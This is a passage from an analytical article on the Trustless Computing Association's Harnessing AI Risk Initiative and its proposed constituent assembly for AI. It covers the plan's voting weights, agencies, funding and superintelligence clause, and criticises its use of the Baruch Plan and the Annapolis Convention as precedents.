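# The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative and its proposed constituent assembly for AI

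## The association, its founder and the idea of a constituent assembly

In 2023 and 2024 the Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva, ran the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for a new world organisation to govern artificial intelligence. The activist and entrepreneur Rufo Guerreschi founded the association and leads it. On 18 October 2023 the association published its central demand, an "Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications" that would write the new organisation's founding charter. Under the timetable in the association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*, a varied group of states would agree on rules for electing the assembly by the end of 2024, and the assembly would sit in Geneva for two months in 2025. No such assembly has met. By late 2026 Guerreschi was running a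 successor group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which was trying to persuade people close to the US president to back a treaty led by the US and China.

### What a constituent assembly is

A constituent assembly is a body that meets to write the founding charter of a new political order, which then takes effect by ratification. The Initiative's model was the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. At an ordinary treaty conference, diplomats sent by governments usually negotiate until nobody objects, so a single determined state can weaken or block the text. Delegates to a constituent assembly vote, so a majority can settle the text over a minority's objections, and the text creates an authority with powers of its own. Under the version the Initiative favoured, an outvoted state could refuse to ratify but could not stop the others from going ahead.

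A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, studies a question and gives only advice, which governments may ignore. Among five ways to bring the public into AI governance, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a global citizens' assembly that would produce consensus reports. A world parliament would be a standing legislature that passes laws under an existing charter. A constituent assembly could create such a parliament, but would dissolve once it had finished the charter.

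In the Assembly's name, "open" means that any state may join at any stage, including at the periodic reviews of the charter, as the Association explained in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*. However, the October call let neither the US nor China take part until both had accepted, and by 2024 the Association was promising temporary privileges to the first states to join. "Transnational" means that citizens take part directly as well as through their governments; the 2024 plan set aside a minority of seats for delegates elected by citizens or chosen by lottery. Guerreschi also called the Assembly "intergovernmental", since states would convene it.

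"Federal" is the most ambitious of these words. In a federation, a central authority holds real power over some matters and the members keep the rest. Guerreschi (2024) used the word in its strong sense in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, where he said the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority free of vetoes, amounted to a "federal and democratic world government". Elsewhere the Association stressed the powers that members keep. Its *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) paired "federal" with "decentralized", and its *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) called for states, firms and citizens to keep as much autonomy as possible.

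The principle of subsidiarity connects the two halves. In the Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, it means that control should rest at the most local level possible, whether that is global, state, community or individual. A ban on a catastrophically dangerous AI system would therefore be a global matter, because laxity in one country endangers everyone, while a town could decide how its schools use AI. The Assembly would have had to decide which matters belonged at each level.

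### The plan of 2007

Guerreschi was campaigning for constituent assemblies long before he took up AI. According to the Association's *Our Journey*, he became an activist for global democracy in 2000, when he met Troy Davis, whose father Garry had interrupted the UN General Assembly in Paris in November 1948 to call for a world constituent assembly. Guerreschi spent six months in New York as Troy Davis's deputy at the small World Citizen Foundation, and worked for a mobile software firm in Seattle. To serve the same end as his activism, he founded a company in 2004 that made open-source tools for online participation in political organisations.

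In 2007 he took a plan to the Geneva congress of the World Federalist Movement, an NGO that has campaigned since 1947 for democratic world institutions. *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?* (Guerreschi, 2007) proposed starting a world constituent assembly within the UN but keeping it out of reach of the five states that hold a veto in the Security Council. He planned to do this through the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto.

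The process was to begin with a caucus of willing states, which the draft tentatively puts at 30 nations with 20 percent of the world's population. These states would pay for long deliberations among social, religious and political groups to produce rules for electing the constituent assembly. They would also accept weighted voting to make up for any lack of diversity among the members. The caucus was to admit every applicant whose government undertook to protect free speech, private communication and the secret ballot for the great majority of its citizens. The undertaking covered only global issues and the citizens' part in the process, so an authoritarian state could in theory have joined without domestic reform.

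When 30 percent of the UN's members had joined, the caucus would start lobbying the rest for a resolution under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows the General Assembly to set up subsidiary bodies. Once the caucus included 50 percent of member states and 50 percent of the world's population, it would pass the resolution if it had not already done so. Deliberation would continue for some years (the draft leaves the number blank) before the rules were final. Each nation would then vote on the rules in a referendum run by the caucus. A "yes" vote would make the nation a member of the constituent assembly and bind it to whatever constitutional treaty the assembly wrote. If the nation broke the treaty, or left within ten years of its approval, all the other members would impose severe economic penalties and other sanctions on it.

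A caucus with half the seats in the General Assembly might still have needed many votes from outside, because the Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) notes in a different context. Nor could an Article 22 resolution have bound anyone to a constitution, because the General Assembly has no power to do that. The binding force had to come from the referendums and the sanctions. The drafters of the American constitution in 1787 sent the states a finished text to accept or reject, whereas Guerreschi would have asked voters to commit themselves before any of the charter was written, and then made it very hard to leave for a decade. That order protects an assembly against states that leave when they dislike the outcome, but it asks a great deal of the voters.

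The Association writes that the congress approved the proposal and that Bill Pace, then the Movement's director, personally supported it. No independent record of the vote has been found. In 2024 the caucus was still a plan.

### From secure computing to AI

Edward Snowden's disclosure of mass surveillance in 2013 turned Guerreschi towards computer security. He concluded that powerful states had compromised information technology at every level, down to the chips and the technical standards. In Brazil in 2014, he met Roberto Gallo, the head of the secure-hardware firm Kryptus, who was working on the same problem. The Association was founded in 2015 and, according to its *Main Publications and Research Documents*, was called Open Media Cluster until 2018.

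Outside sources confirm this part of the story. EIT Digital's *News Archive* records a two-day conference in Brussels in September 2015 that EIT Digital, a European innovation body, organised with Open Media Cluster. Schneier on Security's *Panel at Free and Safe in Cyberspace 2015* (2015) confirms that Guerreschi moderated a panel there. The speakers included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer Bart Preneel and Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. The conference became a series, with eleven editions by spring 2023.

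In *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, the Association defines the "trustless" in its name as describing a system whose users need not take any person, organisation or component on faith, because outsiders can inspect every part on which security depends. Voters can similarly have confidence in a well-run election without knowing the people who count the votes. For sensitive data, the Association proposed server rooms in three countries, not all in the same military alliance. Nobody, including administrators, could enter one unless at least five randomly selected local citizens were present and agreed. Trained citizen witnesses would also watch the critical phases of chip manufacture. The Association disagrees with people who call blockchains trustless, because blockchain users still have to trust their own devices and trust a few powerful participants not to collude.

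The police and intelligence services were also to have lawful access to data through the same rooms. The jury of citizens, accompanied by a lawyer, would check each domestic court order before anyone released data, and a board of 15 experts in law and public security would vet foreign requests. In *From Crypto AG to cyber democracy, liberty and peace*, an announcement of April 2021, the Association acknowledged that its belief in a safe "front door" of this kind went against widely shared ideas. It cited Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly controlled, and argued that the hidden access had stayed with the intended parties. This is an awkward precedent for a scheme about trust, since the firm's customers did not know of the access. The Association proposed to keep the engineering but replace the two spy agencies with a public, international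 body.

That body was the Trustless Computing Certification Body. Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018) proposed it at a conference in Berlin in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, which already listed the critical subsystems of advanced AI among the things it might help to regulate. Guerreschi presented the idea at a UN forum in Geneva the next year, as Digital Watch's *Building the trustless computing certification body* (2019) reports. The Association launched the body in Geneva in June 2021, but in October 2024 *Trustless Computing Certification Body* still described it as a proposal for an intergovernmental organisation. The Association was then looking for founding partners at an average price of two million Swiss francs each.

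In the same document, the Association acknowledges that until March 2023 its first product was to be an ultra-secure mobile device for diplomats, heads of state and others who handle secrets. After states hesitated and AI took off, the Association prioritized a more urgent use for the project, in the control systems of advanced AI.

Secure communications are still relevant to an AI treaty. States can hardly negotiate a demanding treaty remotely if their rivals are reading the messages. The Association's *Harnessing AI Risk*, the first version of the Initiative's proposal, cites a remark by Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN that Covid had delayed agreement on a reform of the Security Council veto by two years. The Association inferred that remote channels had not been good enough for the talks. Once a treaty is in force, its members also need to trust what monitoring equipment reports about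 each other's AI systems, and they won't if a rival could have tampered with it. Both points would apply to almost any AI treaty that depends on verification. The Association also wanted the new organisation to set rules for social media and messaging, partly because whoever controls those channels can sway the public and the negotiators. This would have given the Assembly a second large subject on which states disagree.

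### The diagnosis of 2023

The Association first presented the Initiative on 28 June 2023, at a public event held at the UN by the Community of Democracies, a coalition of democratic states. The Association has variously said that the coalition has 40 members and 32, and has sometimes dated the Initiative's launch to March. No independent account of the presentation has been found. The proposal that the Association published in connection with the event asked a few states, possibly including Switzerland, to meet in Geneva that autumn and agree on the rules for a constituent assembly.

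*Harnessing AI Risk* argued for beginning with an assembly, despite the apparent urgency of the danger, because an organisation strong enough to ban dangerous AI worldwide could itself become a dictatorship or an oligarchy. Guerreschi thought the best protection was to found the organisation democratically, since undemocratic arrangements that founders adopt for convenience may prove impossible to remove later. He pointed to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that control of the company should eventually pass to all of humanity. Guerreschi wrote that Altman might well mean it, but the decision lay with a board that nobody outside the company had chosen. As a further safeguard, the new organisation would hold a fresh constituent assembly every ten years or so, at which states that had joined late could help rewrite the charter.

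The October call also gave reasons why nobody else would do the job. The US and China were racing each other. The AI safety summit that Britain was about to host was open only to "key" nations and Western firms. The EU, the UN, the G7, the G20 and the G77 (a large grouping of developing countries) had issued principles, but the Trustless Computing Association considered these bodies mere forums, unable even to propose what was needed because of vetoes and the need for unanimity. Other countries were too weak to put forward an alternative alone. The association concluded that neutral NGOs and a few willing states had to call the rest together.

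This is too sweeping as a description of how these bodies decide. The General Assembly votes by majority, as Guerreschi's own 2007 plan had relied on, and the EU passes most of its laws without unanimity, including the AI Act it was then negotiating. But no UN body could impose limits on AI that the US or China rejected. The General Assembly can outvote them but cannot bind them, and both are among the five states with a veto in the Security Council, which can bind states. This leaves open whether a new organisation could impose such limits without the two countries. The call itself allowed that "just a few key nations", with companies and intelligence agencies, might have to move first on urgent safety measures.

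Much of the 2007 plan reappears in these texts. The assembly's name is the same except for its subject, and a small group of states would still first agree on "Rules for the Election". The June 2023 proposal again included a very high cost for withdrawal, and weighted voting returned in 2024. The national referendums were dropped, along with the commitment to a charter not yet written. By 2024 the Association wanted states to ratify the finished text, as the American states had done. The subject narrowed from global politics in general to AI and digital communications, the opening group shrank from a tentative 30 nations to as few as seven, and the time for deliberation went from an open-ended number of years to a little over one year.

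The largest change was where the process would start. In 2007 it started from a caucus in the General Assembly. The Initiative would start outside the UN, in Geneva, form its caucus later, and then ask the General Assembly to take the new organisation into the UN system with its autonomy intact. Guerreschi explained in his June 2024 keynote that every attempt to reform the UN since 1945 had been subject to the veto, so the consent of the five powers that hold it had to be the end goal of the process rather than its starting point.

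## How the assembly and the new organisation would work

Under the Trustless Computing Association's plan, the founding states, perhaps only seven, would first agree on the Mandate and Rules. This document would set out what the Assembly may decide and how states and citizens choose its members. The mandate would cover global AI safety standards, bans on unsafe AI, a joint AI developer, and secure IT systems to support all of these.

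In its 2024 case for more inclusive treaty-making, the Association wrote that the first seven states and private AI labs to join would agree on the initial version of these rules. AI companies might therefore have had a say in setting up the assembly that was to regulate them.

The founding states would next recruit dozens of others and convene the Assembly, according to *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, by Guerreschi and the journalist Roberto Savio. The delegates would amend a single draft until a majority or supermajority accepted it. The charter would become binding once 65 percent of the participating states had ratified it, a threshold they took from the US Constitution. Five ratifications would be enough if only the original seven states took part, while an assembly of 60 would need 39.

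### Delegates and votes

Citizens of the participating states would directly elect 20 percent of the delegates, and a lottery would select another 5 percent. The Association does not appear to have specified who would fill the remaining 75 percent, but governments would presumably appoint them, since states were to convene the Assembly. If so, and if each delegate had one vote, the government delegates could win a two-thirds vote without support from the other delegates. The elections were to follow the same procedure in every participating state, which would be hard for a state without free elections.

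The Association wanted to weight votes mainly by population and GDP, because power differed greatly between states and because more than three billion people were illiterate or had no internet access. The charter would commit members to closing this gap in literacy and access, and GDP's weight would fall to zero as they did so. Guerreschi (2024), in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, expected this to take a fixed number of years. Tying GDP's weight to literacy and access is odd, because a country's GDP has little to do with how many people elsewhere can read, and rich states would lose their extra votes by helping to close the gap.

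The Association does not appear to have published a formula. The one below is only an illustration, and it leaves out the temporary voting advantages that the Association promised to early members:

*weight* = (1 − *a*) × *share of population* + *a* × *share of GDP*

The shares are of the group's total. *a* starts at one half, so that population and GDP count equally, and later falls to zero. The table applies the formula to seven real states, first on their own and then with the US and China. The population and GDP figures are rounded 2025 estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates.

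| State | Population (millions) | GDP ($ trillion) | Weight among seven (%) | Weight among nine (%) | Weight among nine when *a* = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 213 | 2.3 | 28.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Indonesia | 286 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| South Korea | 52 | 1.9 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| South Africa | 65 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
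| Kenya | 58 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| United States | 347 | 30.6 | – | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| China | 1,416 | 19.4 | – | 45.3 | 57.5 |

How much influence these weights give each country depends on the majority needed for a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, treats the distribution of votes and the voting rule as separate choices, and the Association left both open. If each country's delegates voted together and a simple majority decided, Brazil and Indonesia could decide any vote among the seven on which they agreed.

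When the US and China join, the original seven keep only a combined 21 percent or so of the votes. China could win a simple majority with the support of either Brazil or Indonesia. The US would need both of those countries and at least two others to outvote China. Under a two-thirds rule, China could block any decision alone, and the US, with just under a third of the votes, could do so with any one ally. The US and China together could pass any decision.

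It would be hard to persuade the US government to accept the voting shares in the last column. As GDP lost its influence, the US share would fall from a third to a seventh, while China would gain an outright majority. A wider membership would make this result less extreme, since India alone has more people than China, but the US would still be agreeing to lose votes steadily.

Guerreschi and Savio proposed counting each state equally in ratification, rather than weighting its vote. With nine participants, six ratifications would bring the charter into force. The seven smaller states could adopt it without either superpower, even though the superpowers would have held nearly four-fifths of the votes when the Assembly drafted it.

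### The rule that the US and China must join together

The US and China could apply at any stage, but the Association would suspend either one's participation until the other had joined. The Association set the same condition for the G7 and the G77 in the original call of October 2023. Guerreschi repeated the rule for the two superpowers in his June 2024 keynote, but his article with Savio says they would be welcome at any time and does not mention the condition.

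The rule makes sense because either superpower, joining alone, would hold most of the votes. If it joined the seven states in the example, China would have 68 percent and the US 56 percent. The organisation would then look like that superpower's alliance, and the other would have little reason to trust it. The rule also makes an early commitment safer, because a US signature would not bind the US until China had signed as well.

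But either the US or China could then keep the other out by not accepting the charter. If China accepted it and the US did not, China's participation would stay suspended until the US accepted it too. The rule therefore restores a weaker version of the Security Council veto, which the Association had designed the process to avoid. The remaining members could carry on with their work, but the rule would still affect the organisation's main purpose, because neither superpower would come under the ban on dangerous AI until both did.

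The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter condition of the same type. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US and China have signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

The Association gave four reasons for expecting both countries to join eventually:

- Dangerous AI will be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so even the superpowers need other countries to comply.
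- AI will create so much wealth, if it is safe, that states will have less reason to hoard it.
- In a survey, 77 percent of US voters supported a comprehensive international treaty on AI.
- The US could hardly oppose a process that copies the one behind its own constitution.

The first reason is the most persuasive, because it appeals to an interest both governments have, whatever they think of each other. The second leaves out military power, which is relative, so a state that becomes richer may still fear a rival that becomes stronger. The survey question was about a treaty in general, and people who support one may not support an assembly in which other countries can outvote the US. The fourth reason is mostly rhetorical. Guerreschi added in *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* (2024) that the superpowers could trade a dangerous arms race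 for "soft power leadership" in a richer and safer world.

By 2026 there was some evidence for the first reason. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol on the most advanced models, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. However, two governments can agree on a protocol without giving anyone else a vote, so it is as much an alternative to the Assembly as a step towards it.

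To win the superpowers' consent, the Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* offered them substantially more voting weight, while inviting them to join at the same time. (The Future of Life Institute is a US non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.) Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, also offered powerful states a larger share of the benefits of AI. In the nine-state example, such an offer would come on top of the 79 percent that the two superpowers already hold.

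### The three agencies

In 2023 the Association proposed three intergovernmental organisations, which by 2024 had become three agencies of one.

The AI Safety Agency would set global standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, including research into it. In the June 2023 version, the Association wanted to extend the surveillance that already tracks terrorists and rogue weapons programmes to leading AI researchers and all sizeable data centres. The agency would coordinate intelligence services and police forces to do this. States or firms that developed dangerous AI would face embargoes or "surgical joint military action". The 2024 descriptions keep the ban but do not list these penalties.

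The IT Security Agency would take over the Association's older project of certifying secure computer systems. Its standards would apply to diplomatic communications, to social media, and to the systems that control and monitor advanced AI, such as those that install updates or check compliance. The Association estimated that the first systems would cost less than 100 million Swiss francs and take under two years. The agency would immediately require AI and social media companies to offer a paid alternative to services funded by advertising, verify users' identities while still allowing pseudonyms, and make users disclose when content came from an AI.

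The third agency, the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, would try to lead or jointly lead the world in what the Association called "human-controllable AI". The June 2023 version defined this as AI with an estimated risk of human extinction or severe catastrophe below one in a million over the next hundred years, or a similarly tiny figure that members would agree on. Nobody has a method for measuring such a small risk in a new technology. For comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 25 percent, as Guerreschi noted in *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition* (2024). The Initiative's submission to the Future of Life Institute openly called for a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe AI. The organisation would update this definition regularly, and whoever controlled it would hold much of the organisation's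 power.

The proposed Lab also became less of a monopoly over time. Under the June 2023 plan, member states would hand over all their advanced AI, including military systems, to a laboratory in a neutral country or on a large nuclear-powered ship that moved between world ports. Members would make it a crime to work on dangerous AI projects abroad, and might conscript researchers. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's later *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes that companies contribute staff and some of their intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the Lab's technology. They could continue developing their own models within safety limits.

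A business partnership with the Lab is easier for companies to accept, but it creates a conflict of interest because the AI Safety Agency would have to police both the Lab, its sister agency, and the Lab's partners. The Association promised checks and balances but did not say who could order the Lab to stop.

### Chips and computing power

A new laboratory would need a very large number of specialised chips, and the US restricts their export. The Initiative aimed for "mutual dependency" rather than expecting its members to produce everything themselves. Guerreschi took this idea from a former head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If members controlled some essential parts of the supply chain, a superpower that cut them off would also hurt itself. His examples were ASML, the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, and the chip makers of Taiwan and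 South Korea. He compared the result to nuclear deterrence, with "compute caps", or limits on computing power, to stop dangerous systems from spreading.

In the seven-state example, the Netherlands and South Korea would bring such assets, but they also depend on the US, since ASML and the other firms rely on American suppliers, as Guerreschi acknowledged. The balance would hold only if these states were willing to risk a trade conflict with the US for the Lab's sake. It would also hold only as long as advanced AI needed huge amounts of computing power, as Guerreschi said.

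The Initiative also considered designing and making its own chips. The EU is committing around $50 billion to chip manufacturing, much of it for older types of chip, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026). That is more than three times the Lab's starting budget.

### A ban on states outside the treaty

The ban was to apply worldwide, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the Assembly's rules could not change this. Members could only offer non-member states incentives to comply or punish them for refusing.

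The main inducement was access to the Lab's technology, which might attract a medium-sized country with no leading AI company of its own. It would mean little to the US or China unless the Lab overtook their companies. Embargoes would also put little pressure on the two superpowers, because the seven states in the example have a combined GDP of about $8 trillion, against their $50 trillion. Military action would be illegal under the UN Charter except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the US and China both have a veto.

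A few holdouts could defeat a ban. Most countries joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built them, and North Korea left and built them too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses these cases to argue that a single superintelligence built outside a treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

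Guerreschi conceded much of this. In his appeal to the AI labs, he wrote that meeting the Initiative's safety goals would require all or nearly all the AI superpowers to join. He and Savio argued that a treaty without them would still give its members more leverage over trade and safety rules. That may be true, but such a treaty would mainly create an industrial alliance, and the people of its member states would still be exposed to whatever the US and China built.

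### Paying for the Lab

The Lab was to start with at least $15 billion, more than twelve times the Initiative's figure for the annual budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Most of the money would come through project finance, a method common for dams and toll roads, in which investors lend to a separate company and are repaid from the project's income. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors would supply the capital. States and companies would sign contracts to buy or license the Lab's products before those products existed, which would make repayment more certain.

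However, a dam can earn money for fifty years, while a leading AI model may be out of date within one or two. Lenders would need their money back quickly or would want governments to guarantee the purchases, and those guarantees would leave taxpayers with most of the risk.

Investors would hold non-voting shares, so that they could profit without controlling the Lab. Yet the fact sheet in the same document promises early investors "decision-making influence". The first seven states and AI labs would also receive temporary economic and voting privileges, although the Initiative described the Lab as open to all on an equal footing. Some reward for early members is easy to defend, since they take the greatest risk, but founders could use their extra votes to extend their privileges.

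The larger difficulty is that the Initiative expected the $15 billion to grow fivefold to tenfold every year, unless someone invented much more efficient AI. After two years, the Lab would need between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion. It was supposed to become financially independent in three or four years, but even at the lower rate it would need almost $1.9 trillion after three years.

For a Lab that opened in 2024, the two-year figure would apply to 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that total AI investment that year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The thirtieth-largest economy produces a little over half a trillion dollars a year. The Lab alone would have needed about two-thirds of that amount at the lower rate and nearly three times it at the upper, whereas any one company spends only part of the industry's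 total. Costs may have risen more slowly than the Initiative assumed, which would make the Lab cheaper, but a later funding request by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI still put its budget at several hundred billion dollars.

### The superintelligence clause

The new organisation was meant to protect humanity from superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every task and might escape their control. But the Association never ruled out building one. In June 2023 it wrote that the Lab might raise its limits as safety research improved, and might even release "a sort of AI God", a superintelligence that was likely to benefit humanity.

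The Initiative's 2024 plan for the Lab added a second ground, under which the organisation might relax its requirements on loss of control, or deliberately release a superintelligence, if there was a growing risk that somebody else would release a more dangerous one. It would do so only after wide participation and careful thought.

Only the first ground depends on evidence that the technology has become safer. The second resembles the reasoning that the Initiative attributed to the AI companies, which were pressing ahead partly because they thought the race was unstoppable and trusted their own methods more than their rivals'. With the US and China outside the treaty, the organisation would probably face a rival close to superintelligence.

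The Initiative did not say what majority this decision would require. If the organisation voted as the Assembly does in the nine-state example, a simple majority would allow China and either Brazil or Indonesia to release a superintelligence against the wishes of the other seven members.

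## Does the history of treaty-making support the plan?

The Initiative justified its procedure mainly by appealing to history. Guerreschi's keynote of June 2024 and his article with Savio make much the same argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Vetoes and the need for unanimity defeat strong treaties, as they defeated the Baruch Plan.
2. The founding of the United States shows that a few states can start a process that ends in a federation.
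3. States can repeat that process worldwide for a single technology.
4. The great powers can join late.

The plan depends on all four. Abolishing vetoes would achieve little if the Baruch Plan failed for some other reason, and a federation cannot ban the great powers' AI if they never join.

### Did the veto defeat the Baruch Plan?

On 14 June 1946, the US negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his country's plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. The system would take effect in stages, and the US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

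Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he wanted states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Guerreschi and Savio write that both plans would have escaped the veto, but only the American one would have.

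On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), covering the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto. The Security Council asked for a second report, and the talks continued until May 1948, when the Commission announced that it was deadlocked. It had met more than 200 times, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the majority's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its first bomb.

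Guerreschi attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to the veto, which certainly mattered. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, calls the dispute over it a major obstacle. Wu also notes that the US had itself insisted on a veto when the UN Charter was written, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. Baruch's manner made things worse. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from the period, describes him giving Gromyko three days to agree.

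But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The historian David Holloway examined Soviet cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and found that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but he does not take this as a sign that they wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The Americans were hardly more willing, because they had sent most of their army home, relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years.

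Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a likely enemy. The order of the stages was also a problem because the Soviet Union had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the US could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". In its October 2023 call, the Association recommended Dafoe's analysis of the plan, but that analysis gives little support to the idea that better voting rules would have saved it.

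The December 1946 vote is the best evidence against that idea. Ten of the Commission's twelve members (83 percent) supported the report, more than the 65 percent the Initiative would require for ratification. Under the Initiative's rules, those ten states could have ratified a charter and brought it into force, but the Soviet Union would have stayed out and continued building its bomb.

Guerreschi can still take some encouragement from this history. Less than a year after Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed utopian was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this can happen when a technology is extremely disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed, though they warn that support may be cynical and short-lived. They also list ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Today's great powers know more about each other and have more compatible economic systems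 than the US and the Soviet Union did. But private companies develop most AI, its economic value is greater, and breaches of an agreement would probably be harder to detect.

The Trustless Computing Association also compared the stakes of its Assembly to those of the San Francisco conference that approved the UN Charter, which it dated to 1946, although the conference met from April to June 1945. Delegates from 50 states decided by a two-thirds majority, so the smaller states had the votes to strike out the veto. Australia led an attempt to narrow it, which failed after the great powers made it clear that there would be no organisation without the veto. The Association complained that the conference had largely ratified a draft agreed by the winners of the war. However, the winners' power came from their ability to refuse to join, which different voting rules would not have changed.

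Consensus can produce a strong treaty. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 in a forum that works by consensus, and it bans a whole class of weapons and allows inspections at short notice. The US, Russia and China all joined. But by then the major powers had largely lost interest in using chemical weapons, whereas they very much want to use AI.

### From Annapolis to ratification

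American history is better evidence that requiring unanimity can paralyse a union. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, could be amended only with the consent of Congress and every state legislature (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024). In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked an import duty that would have given Congress its own income, and New York defeated a second attempt in 1786.

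In January 1786, Virginia invited the other twelve states to a meeting about trade, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Mount Vernon Conference & The Annapolis Convention*. Twelve delegates from five states met in Annapolis that September. Guerreschi's keynote describes two states convening three more. He may have had in mind the Mount Vernon conference of 1785, where Virginia and Maryland settled disputes over shared waters. But Maryland sent no delegates to the Annapolis meeting, even though Annapolis is in Maryland.

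The delegates from the five states had met to discuss trade, but decided that too few states had come for them to start work. They used this failure to call for a larger convention in Philadelphia in May 1787, with a wider agenda. Under their report, which Alexander Hamilton drafted and which appears in CSAC's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis* (2024), any changes would still go to Congress and then to the legislature of every state. The delegates had no power to convene anyone, and they proposed neither a federal government of the later kind nor a way around unanimity. Guerreschi and Savio are therefore wrong to write that the five states decided to design and convene a convention "to build a true federation".

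Lawson's *From Annapolis to Philadelphia (1786–1787)* recounts that Congress backed the new convention in February 1787, but only for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. Twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia. They met in secret for nearly four months, twice as long as Guerreschi and Savio say, and wrote a new constitution. It would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, but only among the states that ratified.

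This clearly breached the delegates' instructions. Madison conceded as much in *Federalist, no. 40*, one of the essays written to win support for ratification, but argued that it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve. The number nine was at least familiar, because the Articles already required the assent of nine states for Congress's most important decisions, such as borrowing money (National Constitution Center's text of the Articles).

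New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the US Constitution in June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed within five weeks. North Carolina did not ratify until November 1789. Rhode Island's convention approved the Constitution by two votes in May 1790, shortly after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off the state's trade.

The Initiative gives the ratification threshold as 65 percent, but nine out of thirteen states is 69 percent. The error makes no difference with thirteen states, because 65 percent of thirteen also rounds up to nine. In an assembly of 60, however, a 69 percent threshold would raise the number of ratifications needed from 39 to 42.

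A more important error is that Guerreschi and Savio say the state legislatures ratified the constitution. The framers deliberately bypassed the legislatures, which stood to lose power under it, and submitted it to conventions that voters elected for the purpose. Guerreschi's 2007 plan similarly included national referendums. The Initiative dropped them, leaving the decision to governments and parliaments that would be giving up some of their own authority.

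The precedent still gives the Initiative some support. A group of states escaped a unanimity rule by agreeing that a large majority could go ahead, and the others eventually joined. But Virginia, which called the first meeting, was the largest state in the union. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, also among the most powerful states, helped write the constitution and ratified it early. The last state to hold out was small and had to trade with its neighbours. Under the Initiative, minor powers would start the process, and the likely holdouts would be the two largest economies in the world.

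### Repeating the process worldwide

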